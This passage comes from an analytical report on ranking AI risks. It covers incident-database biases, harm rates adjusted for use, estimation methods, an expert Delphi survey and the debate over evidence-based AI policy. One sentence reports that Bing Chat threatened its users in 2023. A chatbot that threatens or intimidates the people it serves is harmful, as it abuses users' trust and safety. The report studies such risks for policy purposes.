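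The gap for researchers is only five percentage points, and part of it may arise because people labelled the risks in the MIT repository, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 of the 967 risks (3.3%) under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere. If it did this at the same rate with incidents, and rarely made the opposite error, more than half of the gap would disappear. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these labels were defensible because the categories overlap.

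A comparison of subdomains is less favourable to the researchers. Fraud and manipulation made up 5% of entries in the March 2025 version of the MIT repository, a third of their share of incidents in Rao and colleagues' data. Other common failures show a similar gap. Lack of capability accounted for 9% of the repository's entries and 26% of the incidents in Mylius's classification, and false information for 3% and 11%. Incidents are concentrated in a few types of failure, while a catalogue has to cover many types that have produced few incidents or none. For example, socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight by the researchers, because such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news.

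The catalogue already has a subdomain for fraud, so the incident data do not reveal a risk missing from it. But they are a reason to deal with fraud before many of the other 23 subdomains, provided that its share of incidents is roughly right.

### Does the press exaggerate fraud?

Journalists may well report AI-assisted fraud more readily than other failures. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational, easily understood stories, such as deepfake impersonations, are over-represented in the databases.

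We can work out how strong this bias would have to be to produce the gaps that Rao and colleagues found. Out of every 100 incidents in their data, 22 involved malicious use and 78 did not. Suppose a malicious incident was twice as likely to be recorded as any other. Correcting for this would leave 11 malicious incidents for every 78 others, or 12% of the total. The same calculation gives the bias needed to close each gap completely:

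| Gap | Share of incidents | Share of listed risks | Bias needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, researchers | 22% | 17% | 1.4 times |
| Fraud and manipulation, researchers | 15% | 5% | 3.4 times |
| Malicious use, developers | 22% | 4% | 6.8 times |

A bias of 1.4 is modest for a database that relies on news, so the claim that researchers neglect malicious use as a whole is weak. The claim about fraud is stronger, but a bias of 3.4 is still possible, especially when a few people contribute most of the reports. Only a very strong bias would overturn the finding that developers neglect malicious use, although the limits of model cards still apply.

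Incident data could also understate scams, since routine ones, and those whose victims never learn that AI was involved, tend to go unrecorded. The press could therefore exaggerate the share of spectacular deepfake scams while missing a larger number of ordinary ones. Even when a scam reaches the database, the tool behind it often remains unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unidentified AI developer.

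RiskNet provides a partial check on the AIID because most of its reports come from the Chinese press. Fraud ranks third in RiskNet with 12%, somewhat below the 15% that Rao and colleagues found in the AIID. Fraud is therefore unlikely to rank highly only because of the tastes of English-speaking journalists or the AIID's editors. But Chinese journalists may like deepfake stories as much as American journalists do, and RiskNet has its own biases because it collects negative news about AI.

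Records that do not depend on journalists would be a better test. Booth mentions one example, Meta's projection, reported by Reuters, that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the figure rough and overly inclusive. If it is approximately right, online fraud is far more common than a few hundred database entries suggest, but the figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. Banks and social media companies are better placed to tell them apart, since they can examine the accounts, payments and advertisements behind individual scams.

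## Adjusting for use and for missing reports

As discussed earlier, a count of incidents can rise because of more use, more harm per use or more reporting. These three factors multiply:

**Recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability is the share of those events that reaches the database. Suppose customers ask pharmacy chatbots 10 million questions about doses in one year, and two answers per million lead to an overdose. If the database records 10% of the overdoses, it gains two entries. The next year customers ask 40 million questions, one answer per million leads to an overdose, and the database records 20% of the overdoses, so it gains eight entries. The count has quadrupled even though the harm rate has halved. If use and reporting had not changed, a fourfold rise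 in the harm rate would also have produced eight entries.

The harm rate also depends on how the AI model is used. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate the expected loss per decision by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average loss when it does. In their invented example, a lender's model makes errors on 3% of 1,000 loan applications a month. If the process is almost fully automated, 85% of the errors go through, causing about 25 harmful decisions a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of the errors, that number falls to between four and five. Incidents could therefore rise because companies have removed human checks, even if the model is as accurate as before.

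### Total harm or harm per use

Rearranging the formula gives two different quantities to rank by:

- **Total harm** = recorded incidents / reporting probability
- **Harm rate** = recorded incidents / (reporting probability × exposure)

An analyst can multiply either the count or the rate by average severity. In the earlier example, the pharmacy chain's chatbot led to three overdoses in three million questions, and the competitor's led to one in 100,000. A health agency trying to prevent the most overdoses should start with the chain, because more of them happen there. A pharmacy choosing a chatbot to buy should prefer the chain's, which leads to a tenth as many overdoses per question. A regulator deciding whether the competitor may expand also needs the rate, because the competitor's chatbot would lead to 30 overdoses if it answered three million questions at its current rate.

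Rates are much harder to use across failure types, because each type has its own unit of exposure. There is no natural way to rank crashes per million miles against bad replies per million conversations. Analysts therefore usually have to rank failure types by total harm, which requires knowing each type's reporting probability but not its exposure. Exposure data are most useful for comparing similar systems and for checking whether one type of failure is becoming more or less likely per use.

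Totals can also be misleading when AI replaces something dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents, such as the crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

### A method for separating use from danger

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working out which of the factors has changed between two periods. The analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm:

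- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** one calendar year

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available. The method has four tiers of evidence:

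1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several incomplete sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harmful events cannot be lower than the number recorded. When that number is adjusted using estimates of use and of missing reports, the result is only as reliable as the weaker estimate.

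Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the direction of the two trends determines the class:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation and perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
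| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keeping current measures in place |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear for at least one trend | Unclear for at least one trend | Better data |

To allow for uncertainty, a program draws many possible values for harm and exposure around the analyst's estimates and classifies each draw. It treats trends within about 5% of flat as unclassifiable. It then outputs a weight for each class, so a borderline case does not have to go into just one.

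The classes do not rank failure types by harm. A type classed as Mitigating can still hurt more people each year than the year before, and Mengesha and colleagues note that a much larger Concentrating problem may deserve attention before an Escalating one.

### Chatbots and self-harm

No source counts the conversations in the monitoring question, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate in three steps:

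1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of its users and its share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for weekly users who show signs of suicidal intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
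3. They multiplied these by the share of bad replies, which they derived from results that OpenAI had published for its models. They used 60% up to July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

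Harm rose, but use rose faster, so the case is most likely Mitigating. The program gave Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. Mengesha and colleagues ran it on the assumption that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. By the paper's formulas, the harmful share falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The weights for Mitigating and Escalating are lower than these figures because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the direction of a trend is in doubt.

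The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% from step 3, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of the three percentages, weighted by the number of conversations. An error in the number of users would change the numbers of harmful and relevant conversations by the same proportion, so each year's share would stay almost the same. The incident data hardly affect these shares, because even the highest database count, which composite entries inflated, was far below the estimate of 4 million.

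The result therefore depends on whether the percentages are right for all chatbots and all conversations. OpenAI measured them on conversations it called "challenging", so bad replies may be less common in ordinary ones. Models also tend to behave worse in long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less than ChatGPT, whose share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, designed its chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say.

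Comparing whole years also hides when the change happened. On these assumptions, the share of bad replies did not start to fall until August 2025. It then fell so quickly that there were about 80% fewer harmful conversations in December than in July, even though more people were using chatbots. The December figure would therefore have been more useful than the yearly one for deciding what to fix in January 2026.

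### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

The method could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Mengesha and colleagues used two consecutive years of Verizon's breach data. Recorded breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records did not give the size of the firm, so the fall may be noise. The number of attempted attacks, which is the exposure, is unknown.

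Deepfake investment scams also could not be classified. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But nobody knows how many Americans saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Harm and exposure are probably both rising, and the evidence is too weak to show which is rising faster. A third case, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, could not be classified either.

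The method cannot yet show whether fraud, which is at or near the top of most incident rankings, is becoming more or less dangerous per attempt. A rough total is easier to estimate because it does not require exposure data. About 4,400 of the investment-fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If that held for these scams, there would have been about 92,000 victims. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 matching entries for the same year in the AI Incident Database (AIID), although one entry can cover many victims.

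### Driverless cars

The data on driverless cars is much better than the data on chatbots or scams. Since 2021 the US government has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the country, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. By Waymo's own calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

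An independent study of an earlier period also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 in the same cities, leaving out freeways:

| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
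|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues could not just divide the number of official reports by the number of miles, because companies had to report far more than human drivers do. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported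 each one to the police. Only 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver. These judgements are subjective, but without them the comparison would have been unfair to Waymo.

Even here, the exposure data come from one company. The government does not require operators to report mileage, and other operators publish little or none. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its driverless service, had 50 crashes that met the same criteria, but IIHS could not calculate its crash rate.

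A low crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these events would not affect its crash rate. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions.

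### The insurers' ratio

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one for the most capable general-purpose AI systems in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They built an incident index and a usage index, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models.

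Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Trout and colleagues tested this result by recalculating the ratio with one or two of the data sources removed each time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and missing data for 2023 explain at least part of the exception.

This makes it very likely that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use. It is weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the ratio also depends on how likely incidents are to be reported. If the share of harmful events that reached the index had fallen by 80% in two years, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no change in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID entries increasingly undercount incidents, because the press loses interest as AI becomes routine. A banned account, however,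 may represent harm that the company prevented, and companies ban more accounts when they invest more in detection.

The result also depends on how use is measured. AIID incidents roughly doubled over the two years while companies' spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. The only comparison within a single company showed a fall of about 12%, as OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold.

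The ratio doesn't help much with ranking because it combines every type of failure and counts a wrongful death the same as a false refund policy. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, so insurers could face larger losses even if incidents per use are falling.

### Manski bounds

One way to deal with missing reports is to calculate the full range of answers they could produce. This approach is known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Srivastava and Sah recommend it for the AIID but do not calculate any bounds themselves.

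Suppose a database contains 60 frauds and 40 cases of false information, and the analyst knows that another 100 incidents of these two types went unreported. If none of the missing incidents were frauds, fraud would account for 60 of 200 incidents, or 30%. If all of them were, it would account for 160 of 200, or 80%. The true share lies between these figures, so the data do not show which type is more common. The analyst could be certain that fraud was more common only if fewer than 20 incidents were missing.

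The calculation requires no assumption about what the missing incidents are like, but it needs an upper limit on how many there are. We have no reliable limit for AI incidents, and a very large share of them probably goes unreported. If 99% were missing, the 100 known incidents would be part of a total of 10,000, and the share of fraud could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%.

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming more. For example, if a fraud is between one-fifth and five times as likely as a case of false information to be recorded, then the true share of fraud is between 23% and 88%. Either category could still rank first. To put fraud first, a publisher would have to argue that a fraud is less than 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as a case of false information is, because the database has 1.5 times as many frauds.

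### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing events from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked animals are in a second catch.

Suppose the AIID lists 60 deepfake frauds in a country, the police list 40, and 12 are on both lists. The AIID therefore has 12 of the 40 police cases, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all the frauds, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The general formula is:

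**Estimated total = (events on list 1 × events on list 2) / events on both lists**

The two lists contain 88 different frauds between them, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

This method works only if being on one list does not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor (AIM) don't meet this condition because both rely on the news. If 200 frauds occur and newspapers cover 50 of them, the AIID might record 40 of those 50 and AIM 45, with 36 in both. The formula then gives 40 × 45 / 36 = 50, which is the number of frauds in the news and leaves out the other 150.

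A second list should therefore come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as police files, insurance claims or hospital records. Even then, the press may learn of some cases from the police, which would make the estimate too low. The analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. If the analyst failed to match half of the 12 shared frauds because the lists described them differently, the estimate would double to 400.

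### Why stable biases do not rescue a ranking

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. If a database records 5% of harmful events in each of two years, and its entries double from the first year to the second, the number of harmful events has also doubled, and the analyst can work this out without knowing the 5% figure.

The argument is sound, but reporting is often unstable. Press coverage of chatbots and self-harm grew sharply between 2024 and 2025, as the earlier search of AIM showed. Even the rules for mandatory crash reports have changed. Mengesha and colleagues calculated that crashes of automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, and gave this case a weight of 91% for Mitigating. But they do not adjust for a change on 16 June 2025, when the government stopped requiring companies to report many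 minor incidents. Waymo (2025) mentions this change in the notes to its crash data.

The effect could be large. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor to report to the police. If the new rule had removed that share of the reports in the second half of 2025, and the cars had driven equally far in each half, a constant rate of 9.4 would have appeared to fall to 5.7. The new thresholds differ from the researchers' test, so the real effect may have been smaller, but it could still explain much of the apparent improvement.

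Even perfectly stable reporting would not be enough to rank failure types, because unequal recording rates can reverse their order, as shown earlier. Suppose a database always records 20% of frauds and 1% of privacy losses:

| | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 | Actual, year 1 | Actual, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 150 | 500 | 750 |
| Privacy loss | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

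The database correctly shows that fraud grows by 50% and privacy loss doubles, but it ranks the two types in the wrong order in both years. Fraud and privacy loss have different reporting probabilities, which cancel only when the analyst compares the same type across years.

Ranking failure types by how fast they grow would avoid this problem, but a type that went from one incident to three would rank above one that went from 1,000 to 2,000. It would be more useful for a publisher to show the trend next to each type and rank the types by estimated total harm. Those estimates require a separate reporting probability for each type, or at least for those that could rank near the top. Fraud complaints, crash files and hospital records could help estimate that probability for some types, but discrimination and privacy loss rarely leave comparable records.

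## Harms that leave few or no incidents

Some harms would be missing from the databases even if people reported every incident. A catastrophe may be too rare to have happened yet. Job loss and other slow harms may never produce a single event that an editor could record. A new AI system may have an ability that no earlier system had, so older records don't show the danger. A harm-weighted ranking puts all of these at or near the bottom, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

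### What ten years without a catastrophe show

Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe in ten years. If the chance of one is the same every year, p, and the years are independent, the chance of ten clean years is (1 − p)¹⁰. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only those values of p that would make ten clean years less than 5% likely:

**(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.26**

The record is therefore compatible with any yearly chance up to about 26%, including one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 26% chance means an average of 260,000 deaths a year, and a chance of one in 100,000 means ten. A publisher cannot tell from the clean record whether this risk belongs at the top or the bottom of a list. Lowering the upper limit to 3% would take 98 clean years, and lowering it to 1% would take 298.

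Even this upper limit may be too low, because the calculation assumes that the chance has stayed the same even though AI has changed a great deal. If only the last two years are a fair guide to the next one, the upper limit is 78%.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger as a cautionary example. Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a chance of disaster of up to 28% per flight, by the formula above.

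### Heavy-tailed losses

Past averages can mislead even after a catastrophe has happened. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still common enough to make up most of the total. Nuclear power plant accidents are a well-documented case. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), the Fukushima disaster of 2011, with an expected cost of $170 billion, accounted for 60% of the damage from the 184 events studied. The other 183 therefore cost about $620 million each on average. Including Fukushima raises the average to $1.54 billion, about 2.5 times as much.

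Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^−α. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6 for nuclear accidents. If α is 0.5, losses above $1 billion are ten times rarer than losses above $10 million but 100 times larger, so they contribute more to the total. This holds however large the losses get.

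When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023), which analysed 216 nuclear incidents and accidents, also found an infinite average very likely, although it had too little data to estimate α precisely. Real losses have an upper limit, so their true average is finite, but an average calculated from a short record can still be far from it.

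An invented example shows why the recorded average is usually too low. Suppose a type of AI failure costs $1 million in a normal year and $1 billion in a disastrous one, and one year in 50 is disastrous. The true average is about $21 million a year. A ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the recorded average is $1 million. In the other 18% of cases, the recorded average is about $101 million or more, which is much too high. A ranking based on a ten-year record would therefore usually place this failure much too low.

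Replacing the record with engineering models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the nuclear industry's safety calculations with actual losses. The calculations predicted a thin tail, meaning extreme losses would be very unlikely, but the actual losses had a heavy tail.

Nobody has established that losses from AI follow the same pattern. But millions of people can use the same model at once, so one fault could do damage in many places on the same day.

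### Harms that never become events

Suppose the pharmacy chain stops replacing pharmacists who retire, because its chatbot now answers most customers' questions. Over five years, 400 jobs disappear. The chain dismisses nobody, so there is no event to report. The remaining pharmacists check fewer doses themselves and slowly lose the skill. If the chatbot later gives a wrong dose and no pharmacist notices, the database will gain one incident, probably classified as false information.

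Diffuse harms can also consist of many effects that are each too small to report. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group, but the model may still associate that group with different ideas and describe its members differently. Seeing one such description gives a user little to complain about.

Statistics can reveal some of these harms. To measure job loss, an analyst would compare employment with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. For political power, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a published index of democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the index. In the institute's survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two more would join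 them by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

But statistics rarely identify a cause, whereas an incident report links one harm to one system, if imperfectly. A democracy can become authoritarian for many reasons, and an economist who finds fewer jobs than expected still has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and trade.

### Abilities newer than the data

An incident database describes the AI systems that people were using when the incidents happened. A ranking made in 2021 would have given little weight to deepfakes, which have since become a leading source of incidents. More reporting would not have changed this, because good deepfakes were not yet easy to make.

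Close observers also misjudge when new abilities will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was roughly right on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. Many forecasters had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on such a test.

### The Delphi study

The main alternative to ranking by incidents is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, the experts saw anonymous summaries of one another's ratings and reasons, and could change their own.

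For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over the five levels of the severity scale shown earlier, for the period up to 2030. Someone who put 10 points on Minor, 40 on Substantial, 30 on Severe and 20 on Catastrophic would have given the risk a mean severity of 3.6 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

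The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
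|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's unintended goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others, so the two overlap.

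The means span only 0.05 of a point, so the order within the top five means little. Taking a mean also assumes that the ordinal levels are equally spaced. If an analyst weighted the levels by their financial bands instead, the chance of catastrophe would largely determine the order, and competitive dynamics would fall from joint first to fourth of the five. That order is also uncertain, because the intervals in the third column overlap.

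### Experts and incidents compared

False information is the only one of the experts' top five that also ranks consistently high in the incident data. Fraud is missing from the experts' list, although it ranks near the top of most incident rankings.

Competitive dynamics and power centralisation rarely occur as discrete events. If a company cuts its safety testing from six weeks to two because a rival is about to launch, there is no incident to report. If the model later leaks customers' records, editors will file that incident under privacy. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, called competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview for Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The experts' list therefore mixes causes with the harms they produce, whereas an incident ranking mostly counts the harms. An analyst who combined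 the two would count some damage twice.

Power centralisation is harder to record as incidents. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and governments need their work and consent. If AI replaces that work, strikes and consumer choices could lose much of their force even if no AI system malfunctions.

The expert estimates and the incident data differ most on environmental harm. The experts gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with pragmatic mitigations, but it ranks near the bottom in the incident data. Incident databases are badly suited to recording data centre emissions. The expert figure also looks doubtful, because a catastrophe on the environmental scale means devastation across a continent or worse, and only 34 experts claimed relevant knowledge.

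### How far to trust the experts

Some of the high figures may come from the survey's design. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly across the levels would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the highest figures in the table. People who are unsure may put a few points on each level just because the survey lists it. This could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations.

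The thresholds also matter. The researchers first set the financial bar for catastrophe at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests, because estimates suggested that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fell between the two levels. The experts also rated harm over five years, which makes it natural to add up smaller losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster, although AI played no part in many of those crimes.

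Different kinds of harm are also still hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn against combining the probabilities. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. But the risks are probably correlated, and the experts were not asked for a joint figure.

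The choice of panel probably raised the estimates. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and people who worry about AI have more reason to volunteer. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

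In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been considering something the severity scale did not capture. One possibility is psychological harm, which was not among the scale's ten areas, so emotional dependence on a chatbot would have been difficult to grade, however many people it affected.

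Forecasting tournaments give much lower probabilities. The estimates that Saeri and colleagues cite range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people. That death threshold is 800 times higher, and the tournament definition doesn't accept financial or social damage as an alternative to deaths. A large gap would be expected even if both groups held the same views.

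A closer comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, using the same $100 billion threshold for damage but a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 50.

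This suggests that the Delphi figures are too high, or that the other survey's are too low. The difference is partly technical, because the Delphi study reports averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the institute reports medians. The institute's question also required a single event and left out intangible harm.

Forecasters' track records give little help in choosing between pessimists and optimists about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked predictions from 2022. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts 24.6%. But across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters'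 views on long-term risk.

The Delphi study is therefore better evidence about which risks deserve investigation than about how likely they are. It gives good reason to investigate power centralisation, which barely appears in incident data, but a publisher should not multiply its 18% by a million deaths and enter the result in a ranking.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face a similar choice between recorded harm and expert warnings. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* during a debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor later vetoed. They argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence of risk, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk,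 the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

The Delphi study illustrates the strongest argument for this view. Estimates of unprecedented harm depend on who answers and how the question is worded, and a law can stay in force long after the estimate behind it has changed. Anyone can imagine another catastrophe, so legislators need some way to decide which imagined catastrophes justify restrictions.

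Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also exploited demands for proof, calling for more research for years while the damage continued. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies, though this does not show that the statement's argument is wrong.

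Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, such as by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures they must follow, such as registering models, assessing risks or reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence.

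Critics might object that paperwork is a burden and could lead to tighter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They say any stricter rules would follow because the new information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for more transparency, reports of harmful events and an early-warning system, and they apply their high standard only to policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues complain that the plan is too vague for anyone to tell when it is complete. One of its milestones is a taxonomy of risks, which the MIT repository arguably already provided.

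The hardest case is a danger that could be unprecedented and irreversible. Reporting rules would help governments learn about it but would not stop it, and the first incident could be the catastrophe itself. Governments would need other evidence to justify a ban or a limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts many kinds of evidence, including modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues also accept laboratory tests as early warnings. Anyone who ranked risks only by recorded harm would therefore require more proof than either side of the dispute does.

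### Capability tests

A capability test measures what an AI system can do before anyone has used it to cause harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of questions about how to solve problems that arise in experiments with viruses. Researchers can compare a model's score with human virologists' scores.

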